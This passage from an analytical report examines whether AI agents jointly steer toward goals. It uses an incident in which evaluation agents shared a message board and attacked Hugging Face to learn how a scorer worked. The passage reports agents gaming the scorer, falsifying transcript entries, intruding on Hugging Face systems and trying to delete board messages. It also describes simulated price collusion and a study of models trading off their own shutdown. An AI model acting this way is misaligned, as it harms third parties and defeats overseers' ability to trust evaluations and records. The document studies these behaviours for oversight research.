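The totals also allow a rough comparison between the two models. The search for agents that had used the board returned 1,074 transcripts from the research model and 122 from GPT-5.6 Sol. If 95% of the 700 attackers were research-model agents, about 62% of that model's agents on the board joined the attack, compared with about 29% of GPT-5.6 Sol's. The calculation uses rounded figures, and a small error in the 95% would change GPT-5.6 Sol's rate considerably. The two models' agents may also have had different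 budgets or reached the board at different times.

Training could explain a difference like that. An OpenAI researcher told the investigators that agents had been trained to collaborate in certain cases, but the agreed scope did not let them follow this up. OpenAI's technical report on the incident describes the research model as trained for persistence and collaboration between agents, among other things, and adds that agents had access to an earlier, unintended message board during this training.

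That earlier board began in May, when an agent in a training run left a note asking other agents to upload a file it could not reach. Other agents found such notes and added their own. On 6 July, after an outage, OpenAI moved to a fresh copy of the repository, which erased the messages. It restarted its cybersecurity evaluations the next day, and by the afternoon of 8 July agents were again leaving messages for one another.

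Shared training explains the board's return better than joint steering does. A group that was jointly steering would be expected to restore its means of communication after losing it, but the agents of 8 July were new runs that could not read the old messages. They shared a model with many of the earlier agents, and that model had trained while a board existed.

Training is a less complete explanation for what happened afterwards. It may have given the agents a general tendency to help each other, which they then used to pursue a target no one had trained into them, that of fooling this particular scorer. That could still be joint steering, wherever the tendency came from. Wijk and colleagues point out that agents may also have treated requests on the board as instructions. In that case, some of them had no aim beyond obeying whoever gave the assignment.

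It could help to give copies of the model solvable tasks, so that they no longer need a general way to cheat, and see whether they still work on one for the other copies. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR wants outside researchers to be able to run the models involved, try to reproduce the behaviour and search the training data. METR also suggests ablation tests, which remove part of the training data to see whether the behaviour changes. The three investigators could do none of this with the research model because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it after the incident, and because how the behaviour arose in training was outside their scope.

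### What the agents' reasons are worth

Accounts of the attack disagree about its purpose. The Decoder reports that the agents wanted to steal test solutions. OpenAI describes the break-in as a by-product of attempts to solve the evaluation tasks, and reports that agents thought Hugging Face might hold solutions. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the main purpose was to learn how the scorer worked. The downloads of private data would look much the same to an outside observer in each case.

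The agents' beliefs help to separate these accounts. An agent that could already produce its flag had little need for an answer key, but it needed, or thought it needed, to know how the scorer would judge it. An observer who knew that OpenAI's scorer never read the transcripts, and assumed the agents knew this too, would find the attack pointless.

For more direct evidence, the investigators had AI analysts read the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack on 11 July, during the hour when the most agents joined. The analysts labelled each agent's stated reasons for joining, and an agent could have more than one.

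| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, its code, or access to it | 97 |
| Task solutions, or transcripts of other runs | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or login details | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent, or a division of labour | 25 |
| Resetting the program that the agent had to exploit | 25 |
| Helping other agents or the collective | 21 |

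The analysts assigned each agent one main motive. For about 60% it was understanding the scorer or getting its code, and for roughly 30% it was getting solutions or other agents' transcripts. The investigators did not have time to check the labels carefully, and they warn that the line between these two motives was often unclear.

The labels are stronger evidence that the agents had a common target than that they were acting for the group. Nearly all the agents sought the same information, but only about a fifth gave helping others as a reason. Ninety-seven agents could each have tried to understand the scorer for their own benefit. But an agent that took the group's purpose for granted might not mention it each time it chose a job.

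There is some reason to take the agents' written reasoning seriously. They may not have expected to be judged on it, which would make it more useful evidence than messages meant to persuade someone. A search of all the transcripts found no agents trying to manipulate their own reasoning to fool the scorer, although many discussed at length how to deceive it in other ways. One agent considered whether anyone recorded its thoughts and decided that probably only its actions counted. OpenAI tries not to train its models on what they write in their reasoning, and the investigators suggest that this may have left the agents unconcerned about anyone reading it.

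One case shows the difference between private reasoning and public messages. An agent promised the board that it would run an experiment likely to ruin its own task, and later tried to delay it by two hours. Another agent pressed it to keep its word. In its reasoning, the reluctant agent weighed a gut feeling against wasting its remaining budget and decided in favour of "continuity and fairness". Someone with only the messages would have seen the commitment and the delay, but not this deliberation. Even with the reasoning, the case is unresolved, because the analysis did not make clear whether the agent finally ran the experiment.

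The agents' stated principles were a poor guide to what they did. Agents often wrote that the attack went beyond their task, and some asked whether it was ethical, but this rarely stopped them. One justified continuing by writing, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." In one exception, an agent recognised the activity as malicious and stayed out of it. In another, an agent asked the board for permission to email the owner of a private dataset, but dropped the idea after a second agent vetoed it as manipulation of a real person.

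The agents' vocabulary can also mislead. They often wrote "we" when they meant only themselves, as when one noted that "we" had a large budget left. An automated search for plural pronouns would therefore find apparent signs of collective intent almost everywhere. Agents also wrote about teams, owners, deadlines and vetoes as if they belonged to a well-run organisation, but the rules did not work consistently. One agent announced a risky plan, gave the others about 40 seconds to object, and went ahead when none did.

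An agent's stated reason is better evidence when it predicts what the agent does next. The main coordinator hoped that Hugging Face's systems might be connected to the programs that the agents had to exploit. It assigned other agents to look for a connection, and they found none. If that hope was its real reason for supporting the attack, it should have turned to something else. It did seem to lose interest, but its transcript ends soon afterwards, so it may have run out of budget.

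### Gaps and false entries

OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents, and the investigators saw transcripts only from those linked to the board or the intrusion. They could see that agents on the board often cheated and attacked Hugging Face, but they had no comparison group to show how often agents with equally difficult tasks did so without the board. If the agents most determined to cheat were also the most likely to find the board, it would appear to cause behaviour that had led them there.

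The records were fairly complete for the agents the investigators did have. Of 100 random messages from the board, they traced 93 to the exact action that posted the message and another six to a likely author. They found no source for the remaining one. Many transcripts lacked a section because a run's environment had reset or the recording stopped early. The investigators estimate that they had a bit over 90% of the agents' activity on the board. Some agents also communicated elsewhere, but the investigators believe this was a small minority of the total.

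Losing a tenth of the record has little effect on estimates of how many agents took part, but it could obscure who started a project, because a follower could look like the originator if an earlier message was lost in a reset. The order of events also depends on reconstructed times, since the transcripts recorded only roughly when each run began and ended. When the investigators hid known times and estimated them from neighbouring ones, the median error was 12 seconds and 99.8% of estimates were within five minutes, but the largest error was about nine hours. The test overrepresented parts of the transcripts with many known times, so errors elsewhere may be larger.

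At least 96 transcripts, about 7%, contained falsified actions or results because the agents were testing ways to deceive the scorer. Every case the investigators found was small and obvious, but their automated search missed some falsified entries they knew about from other work, including one by the board's founder. A more thorough falsification might have left no visible sign, though the investigators think they would have noticed some intermediate attempts if agents had got that far.

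Such tampering is a new problem for research on observational data. These agents could alter part of the evidence about themselves, whereas a petrol station's pricing program does not normally write the public record of its prices. Comparing two records helps, because a false entry in a transcript may not match the agent's message from the same time. But the message board was also vulnerable to tampering. OpenAI copied it on 20 July, a day after agents had gained extensive access to the company's systems. The investigators saw agents try and fail to delete messages, but had no transcripts from those last days.

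The AI analysts were another source of error. One missed a large amount of data when it made an early chart, and another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. When the investigators searched for agents that had considered warning a human, the search returned ten examples, but only three to six were real. GPT-5.6 Sol also tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript it was reading. The investigators worry that its summaries made the agents' coordination look more impressive than it was, which would affect any judgment about whether the agents shared a goal. They did not catch it lying but doubt they would have noticed if it had lied.

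These errors affect some findings more than others. The number of messages and the rough number of agents depend mostly on simple searches and on matching messages to transcripts. The agents' motives, the main coordinator's share of assignments and the size of the attack depend on an AI model's judgement of what an agent was doing.

### Before and after finding the board

Some agents found the board on the evening of 8 July, and many more found it after OpenAI launched further groups on 10 and 11 July. An investigator could therefore use difference-in-differences around each agent's first contact with the board, with agents that had not yet found it as the comparison group.

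Suppose that agents which find the board at noon spend 5% of their actions on Hugging Face in the hours before and 45% in the hours after. Agents that have yet to find it go from 5% to 10% over the same period. The estimated effect of the board is

(45 − 5) − (10 − 5) = 35 percentage points

That estimate would be too high if a change in the agents' behaviour led them to the board. Agents usually found it while looking for ways to cheat, often after deciding that their tasks were impossible. An agent that decided this at eleven and found the board at noon might have cheated just as much without it. One check is whether agents were already turning to cheating faster than the comparison group in the hours before contact. If they were, the board cannot account for the whole change.

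The comparison group, agents that had not yet found the board at noon, is also flawed. Most of these agents are in the transcripts that OpenAI supplied because they found the board later. Agents that never found it are missing, including those whose runs ended too soon. The remaining agents may have been more persistent than average or had larger budgets, in which case their behaviour would be a poor guide to what ordinary agents did without the board.

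The board also changed from day to day. An agent that arrived on the first evening mostly found others asking for help with their tasks, while one that arrived on the afternoon of 11 July found an attack under way and usually joined very quickly. A single average would mix these two experiences. As with the staggered bans on rent-setting software, earlier joiners would be a poor comparison group for later arrivals, because the news of 11 July changed the earlier joiners' behaviour too.

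Comparing agents by launch time would be better, because OpenAI, not the agents, chose when each run began. The first runs in the data began at about 21:00 on 7 July, and the first known message board of the new evaluation was in use by 17:00 the next day. The earliest agents therefore had up to 20 hours without a board, while agents launched on 10 or 11 July could find a busy one as soon as they looked. An investigator could compare the first 20 hours of every run in each group, including runs that never used the board, to avoid comparing agents that sought it out with agents that did not.

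Because few agents found the board, the difference between whole groups would be small. If 5% found it and it changed their behaviour by 35 percentage points, the group's average would move by 1.75 points. That could still be detectable with thousands of runs in each group. The comparison would be valid only if the groups had the same mix of models, tasks and budgets, and if nothing else in their shared environment had changed in the meantime. It would also require OpenAI to release transcripts from agents not involved in the incident.

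An interruption on 12 July could serve as a compensation test. At about 01:30, a large fraction of the agents on the board stopped at the same moment. They came from two groups with different starting times, and the investigators think some outside process ended their runs. By early that morning, all eleven agents that an AI analyst had rated the attack's most important coordinators were gone, and activity against Hugging Face fell sharply. By the next day, another agent had become an important coordinator, mostly for a different project.

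The fall in total activity does not show whether the surviving agents compensated, because there were fewer of them to do the work. It would be better to compare how many assignments each survivor gave in the hours before and after 01:30, and to measure how much of the missing agents' work it took over. The attack had also produced little useful information about the scorer by then, so the survivors had a reason to abandon it even if they still shared the aim of fooling the scorer. The comparison should therefore include their other projects, and end before Hugging Face shut out the remaining agents on 13 July.

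## Comparing systems that share a model with systems that do not

About 95% of the agents in the Hugging Face attack were copies of one model, so investigators had few agents running other models to compare them with. Such a comparison can help distinguish coordination from similar behaviour caused by shared training.

### How copies move together without contact

Suppose that 1,000 trading systems each decide once a day whether to buy a certain stock, and that each buys with a probability of 0.5. If they decide independently, the proportion that buys has a standard deviation of √(0.25/1,000), or 0.016. On about 95 days in 100, between 47% and 53% of them buy. If every pair of systems instead has a correlation of ρ, the standard deviation is

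√(0.25 × (1 + 999ρ) / 1,000)

With ρ = 0.3, this comes to 0.27. The 1,000 systems then vary about as much as three independent ones would.

A shared model can produce that correlation by itself. Suppose all 1,000 systems read the same morning news. On half of days, the model interprets the news as encouraging, and each system buys with a probability of about 0.77. On the other days, the probability is about 0.23. The systems have no information about each other, yet an outsider sees about 770 buyers on one day and about 230 on another.

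This example depends on the systems all seeing the same news. *Three AI-agents walk into a bar* (2026) points out that agents with the same random rule are uncorrelated if each makes its own random draw, but become correlated when they apply similar reasoning to the same history. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026) argues that correlated agents also change the conditions they all respond to, so their errors compound. In the example, if 770 systems buy, the price rises, and all 1,000 see the rise the next day.

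AI traders may also copy each other less than people do. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) describes a study by Hansen and Lee, who repeated a herding experiment with language models in place of financial professionals. The models followed their own private information 61–97% of the time, versus 46–51% for the professionals. If deployed systems behave similarly, they are more likely to trade in the same direction because they interpret news the same way than because they imitate each other.

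### How alike the models are

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models choose the same wrong answer. It excluded right answers because accurate models agree on those anyway. Across 71 models and 14,042 multiple-choice questions, when both models in a pair were wrong, they gave the same answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen among the wrong answers at random. Across 349 models and another 12,032 questions, the figures were 42% and 13%.

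In the larger group of models, sharing a developer was associated with 6.6 percentage points more agreement, and sharing a base architecture with 7.6 points more. Both differences are small compared with the 30-point gap between average agreement and chance, so models from different companies also agree much more often than chance. More accurate models agreed more often on wrong answers, even when their developers and architectures differed. Overlapping training data is a likely reason. *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (2026) suggests this explanation when discussing a study by Jiang and colleagues, which found strikingly similar responses from different models to open-ended prompts.

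Forecasts seem to be even more alike, though these figures need careful interpretation. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026) reports a study in which ten AI forecasters in a prediction market were equivalent to about 1.4 independent ones. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro for the probabilities of 568 events whose outcomes were already known. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.77.

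These models are old, and the measure exaggerates their similarity. Each error is the forecast minus the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not), so the same outcome enters both models' errors. If two forecasters gave unrelated random numbers, with a standard deviation of 0.25, for events that happen half the time, their errors would still have a correlation of 0.25/(0.25 + 0.0625) = 0.8. The three models forecast much better than that, so less of their 0.77 correlation probably comes from this effect, but the figure does not separate the effect from real similarity.

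*The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, Garg and Raghavan, 2026) shows how much such results depend on the baseline. Two models may make the same mistakes because some questions are hard for all models. When the paper reanalysed the question sets that Kim and colleagues had used and allowed for difficulty, the excess correlation shrank sharply and became slightly negative for some pairs.

That correction can also hide real similarity, because it estimates difficulty from the models' own answers. Jo and colleagues trained 40 versions of one kind of prediction program on the same data. When they analysed only those 40, the programs seemed unrelated, because the method counted any question they all got wrong as difficult. The similarity appeared only when the analysis included other kinds of program. An investigator with data only on copies of one model could mistake the effects of the shared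 model for market conditions.

Systems that act independently can provably produce any pattern of agreement if they share a rich enough hidden common cause, even a pattern observed between two systems that message each other all day. Shared training can therefore explain any pattern of agreement unless the investigator specifies beforehand what it could plausibly produce.

### Influence and similarity in older research

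Economists and statisticians faced this problem long before AI. Manski (2006), in *Identification Problems in the Social Sciences and Life*, calls it the "reflection problem" and compares it to watching a person and a mirror image move at almost the same time. Someone who knew nothing about optics could not tell whether the image moves the person, the person moves the image, or something else moves both, no matter how often they watched.

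Manski (1991), in *Identification of Endogenous Social Effects*, sets it out formally. In a simple version, a system's buying y depends on the day's news z and on the group's average buying ȳ:

y = γz + βȳ

Suppose each system's buying is βȳ + γz, where ȳ is the average buying across systems and z is the news, which they all see. Then ȳ = γz/(1 − β). If average buying rises by 2 points for each unit of good news, β = 0 and γ = 2 fit the data, so the systems may be ignoring one another. But β = 0.5 and γ = 1 fit equally well, and in that case half of each system's response comes from the others. More days on which all the systems see the same news would not distinguish the two cases.

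An investigator can tell whether the systems in a group influence one another when news reaches only a random half of them. Suppose the news raises the group's average on some measure of behaviour by 1 point, whether or not the systems influence one another. If they ignore one another, the half that got the news rises by 2 points and the rest do not move. If they influence one another, the first half might rise by 1.5 points and the rest by 0.5. The investigator must already know who belongs to the group, though, because data on behaviour alone are not enough to work out whose behaviour each member responds to, as Manski shows.

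Members of a network often choose their contacts, which complicates the comparison. In *Homophily and Contagion Are Generically Confounded in Observational Social Network Studies*, Shalizi and Thomas (2010) imagine two friends, Ian and Joey, who both jump off a bridge. Joey may have inspired Ian, or they may have become friends because both love thrills. If an unrecorded trait affects both who connects with whom and how they behave, researchers cannot separate influence from similarity without strong further assumptions. In simulated networks of 400 people who never influenced each other, friends' past behaviour still helped to predict a person's later behaviour. In about 77% of 5,000 runs, the apparent effect was also lopsided in the way real influence would be.

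AI agents may also choose contacts that resemble them. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026) cites research by Papachristou and Yuan in which language models that formed networks preferred links to models like themselves. Researchers can seldom account for this by recording every relevant trait, which *Challenges to estimating contagion effects from observational data* (2017) considers generally impossible unless they closely control the data collection and can gather very rich data.

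The opposite mistake is also possible. In another simulation by Shalizi and Thomas, people mostly had neighbours of their own type and copied them at random. Their choices were unrelated to type at first but became associated with it over time. Similarly, if copies of a model talk mainly to each other, a habit that started with one copy could spread and look like a product of their training.

### Crossing shared models with contact

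A better comparison sorts pairs of systems by whether they run the same model and by whether they are in contact, meaning that each can observe the other's actions through messages, prices or shared files. The table shows where each explanation predicts that two systems' actions will be correlated.

| Explanation | Same model, contact | Same model, no contact | Different models, contact | Different models, no contact |
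|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared training | Yes | Yes | Weakly | Weakly |
| Common shocks | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Human operators | If owners give similar orders | If owners give similar orders | If owners give similar orders | If owners give similar orders |
| Each system's own goal | If the other's actions affect its profit | No | If the other's actions affect its profit | No |
| Joint steering through contact | Yes | No | Yes | No |
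| Joint steering through shared dispositions | Yes | Yes | No | No |

Suppose that an investigator measures these correlations between pairs of trading systems:

| | Contact | No contact |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| Different models | 0.25 | 0.10 |

Contact adds 0.15 among different models, which a shared model cannot explain. It adds slightly more among copies (0.20), perhaps because copies understand each other more easily, as the agents in the Hugging Face incident seemed to. A shared model adds 0.20 without contact. The remaining 0.10 could come from common news or from training data that all the models share.

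The comparison isolates the effect of contact but does not identify the goal behind it, so the investigator still needs a change in circumstances, such as the bypass near the two petrol stations.

The four groups must face the same news and have similar owners, and whether systems are in contact must not depend on anything else that affects their behaviour. The test of American rental software had to distinguish landlords who used the same program from those who used different ones, but landlords had chosen their own programs, so the groups may have differed in other ways.

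The investigator must also know which systems share a model. Kim and colleagues found that two models from different companies, Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3, gave the same wrong answer 99.87% of the time when both were wrong. They knew of no publicly stated connection between the two. What agents are told about each other also matters. In the consensus games of *Prompted Identity Degrades Cooperation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026), agents formed factions according to the identity labels they could see, regardless of which model they ran. An investigator could therefore attribute to the model a difference that the labels caused.

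### Markets that mix models

Lee compared same-model and mixed markets in a simulation with four competing sellers. Each seller saw all the prices from the last 20 rounds but could not send messages. The sellers ran inexpensive versions of Gemini, Claude, GPT and DeepSeek, and Lee ran each combination of models 20 times, for 200 rounds each time. The profit score is 0 at the competitive level and 1 at the most the four sellers could earn together.

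| Models in the market | Average score |
|---|---|
| Four Claude | 0.79 |
| Four Gemini | 0.72 |
| Four DeepSeek | 0.24 |
| Four GPT | −0.15 |
| Two Gemini, two Claude | 0.92 |
| Two Gemini, two DeepSeek | 0.73 |
| Two Claude, two DeepSeek | 0.33 |
| One of each | 0.02 |

The all-GPT markets scored badly because prices mostly drifted above the most profitable level, not because the sellers competed. Across all combinations, mixed markets averaged 0.31 and same-model markets 0.40, a difference that was not statistically significant. Some mixed markets scored high, which shows that sellers can reach very profitable prices without sharing a model. Lee also cites Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues, who found about as much collusion between models from different providers as between copies of the same model.

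Markets with one seller of each kind scored 0.38 below the same-model average. After correcting for the seven mixed combinations that Lee compared, this difference is significant in some tests but not in others.

The first round shows what copies of a model do before any seller has seen another's price. Every Gemini seller opened at 3.00 and every Claude seller at 2.50, in all 220 cases for each model. The best joint price was about 2.05. In 16 of the 20 all-Gemini markets, the sellers lowered their prices and earned close to the joint maximum. In the other four they stayed at 3.00, where each earned less than half of what it would have earned under competition. Sellers in these four markets described their position as a stable cooperative equilibrium, but a group pursuing joint profit would have cut the price. An outsider who saw four identical, lasting high prices could easily have mistaken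 this shared habit for a cartel.

The threat of punishment does not seem to have kept prices up either. When a rival undercut a Gemini seller after round 30, the seller lowered its price in the next round only 22% of the time. Demand never changed during the simulation, so the simulation does not show whether any of these groups would have adjusted their prices if the best joint price had changed.

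### Negative controls

A negative control is an outcome that the suspected confounder should affect but joint steering should not. Suppose an investigator suspects 1,000 trading systems of propping up one company's stock, and finds a correlation of 0.30 between their purchases of it. For 50 other stocks that the systems have no reason to support, the correlation is 0.27. Shared training, or exposure to the same news, then probably accounts for most of the similarity.

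This conclusion assumes that the confounder affects both kinds of stock equally and that any steering does not affect the control stocks. If the systems were supporting a whole industry and the control stocks belonged to it, the comparison would hide the steering.

A third system can serve as the control. Shalizi and Thomas describe a design by Elwert and Christakis for testing whether a friend influences a person. It adds a third person who resembles the first as much as the friend does but has no influence on them. For petrol station A and its neighbour B, the control could be a distant station C that runs the same program as both. If A's price follows B's more closely than it follows C's, this suggests that B influences A. But C must resemble A as much as B does, and the investigator has to allow for local events that affect only A and B.

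Methods for detecting coordination also need to be tested on agents that do not communicate. *Hidden Coalitions in Multi-Agent AI* (2026) reports a test on 12 agents that had trained separately and exchanged no information. Members of the same group took the same action 98.4% of the time, and two standard methods of grouping agents by behaviour found three coalitions that did not exist. A measure based on the agents' internal activity found no coalitions when each agent received its own inputs, but it also found false ones when all the agents received the same inputs.

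### Updates that reach some systems first

A vendor that updates its model for some customers before others creates a natural experiment. Suppose that a new version of a pricing program charges 3 pence less for petrol. Stations that still run the old version cut their prices by 2 pence if they have an updated neighbour and by 0.5 pence if they do not. The estimated response to the neighbour's update is

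(−2) − (−0.5) = −1.5 pence

Both groups still run the old version, so a shared model cannot explain this difference. Ordinary competition between neighbours can explain it, so the response alone is not evidence that the systems jointly pursue a goal.

The estimate is valid only if the order of the updates was unrelated to how prices would have changed without them. A vendor that first updates customers who complain about weak sales would break this assumption. The comparison stations must also have no contact with updated ones, and the investigator must know when each system changed.

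Even an experimenter may not know when a provider changed a model. Lee ran half of the simulated markets on 16 September 2026 and half the next day, and could not rule out a model change in between. In markets with two Gemini and two GPT sellers, the average score rose from 0.05 on the first day to 0.65 on the second. One such jump among eleven combinations of sellers could be due to chance or to an unannounced update.

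### Why similar agents cooperate

If copies of a model help each other, they may do so for different reasons. Perrault and Wilder (2026), in *Identity, Incentives, and Cooperative Behavior for AI*, contrast an agent that values its group's success for its own sake with one that helps copies because they share its goals. Only the first would keep helping a copy whose interests came to oppose its own. They think the public evidence from the Hugging Face incident would not make it easy to tell these motives apart.

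Perrault and Wilder tested three models, GPT-5.6 Sol, GLM 5.3 and Claude Fable 5.1, in a fictional setting where models earn credits to pay their running costs and shut down if they cannot. Each model chose between options that paid different amounts to itself and to another model. Perrault and Wilder varied how they described the other model and whether the choosing model's future partners would learn of its choices.

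GPT-5.6 Sol often accepted its own shutdown in return for 10,000 credits for another model when the prompt called that model its "continuation", and almost never when the prompt called it a "fork". Since the rest of the description was identical, Perrault and Wilder attribute the difference to concern for a model that seems close to itself. But GPT-5.6 Sol also valued credits for a different model with similar goals as highly as credits for itself, and it became more generous when its choices would be public. Sharing a model was therefore only one of several reasons it cooperated.

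Another variation tested whether models cooperate with copies because copies are predictable. The prompt stated that the evaluation would run many times and that success meant a high average number of credits per model. A model that expects its copies to choose as it does should then favour them. GPT-5.6 Sol and GLM 5.3 mostly became more selfish, but Claude Fable 5.1, which had been generous to almost every partner, began to value its copies' credits above those of other models.

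One of the three models behaved as that theory predicts, and it did so only after a prompt that made the reasoning easy to find. The credits were imaginary, small changes in wording had large effects, and Perrault and Wilder expect the results to be of limited use for predicting behaviour in other settings.

### A confounder, or a way to coordinate?

These results bear on a disagreement about how to interpret shared training. The method in *Hidden Coalitions in Multi-Agent AI* looks for information passing between agents and treats similar behaviour without it as a false alarm, so shared dispositions are only a confounder. The Gemini sellers that stayed at 3.00 fit this view well, because they had the same habit and did not correct it when it cost all of them money.

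Perrault and Wilder describe how agents with similar enough dispositions might need few messages to coordinate, because each can predict the other. In the Hugging Face incident, for example, copies may have been able to guess where other copies would look for a message board.

Two copies of a model could coordinate without exchanging messages. Suppose each must decide whether to cooperate in a game. Each gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both refuse. If only one refuses, it gets 5 and the other gets nothing. A copy that takes the other's choice as given will refuse, because refusing scores higher whatever the other does. A copy that expects the other to reach the same decision will cooperate, because 3 points is better than 1. If joint refusal instead gave each copy 4 points, two copies that reason this way would both switch to refusing. Such a pair coordinates through its shared model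 and meets the definition of joint steering used so far, which does not require messages.

*Do LLMs Beat Nash?* (2026) found that two copies of a model tend to choose the same action, which helps in games that reward matching and hurts in games where the players must do different things. The benefit was also fragile, since one model, DeepSeek-R1 14B, did well in nearly all types of game with two possible actions but in only one type with three.

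This suggests a test for cases where a group does best when its members act differently from one another. Suppose the 1,000 trading systems would profit most if exactly 500 of them bought each day. Shared habits would make the number of buyers swing widely, and independent choices at even odds would give a standard deviation of about 16. If the number stayed within two or three of 500, neither shared habits nor independent choices could explain it. The systems would have to be adjusting to each other or following fixed roles, for example because half the owners had told their systems always to buy.

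When acting alike serves the group, the behavior of copies that have no contact with one another needs separate attention. Subtracting it as background also subtracts any steering that works through shared dispositions. A change in circumstances can distinguish such steering from a fixed habit, because the habit would stay the same. The distinction also matters for stopping such a group. Cutting off messages would have no effect if the copies coordinate by predicting one another. Replacing some copies with a different model might work, although mixing models did not reliably make the sellers in Lee's markets more competitive.
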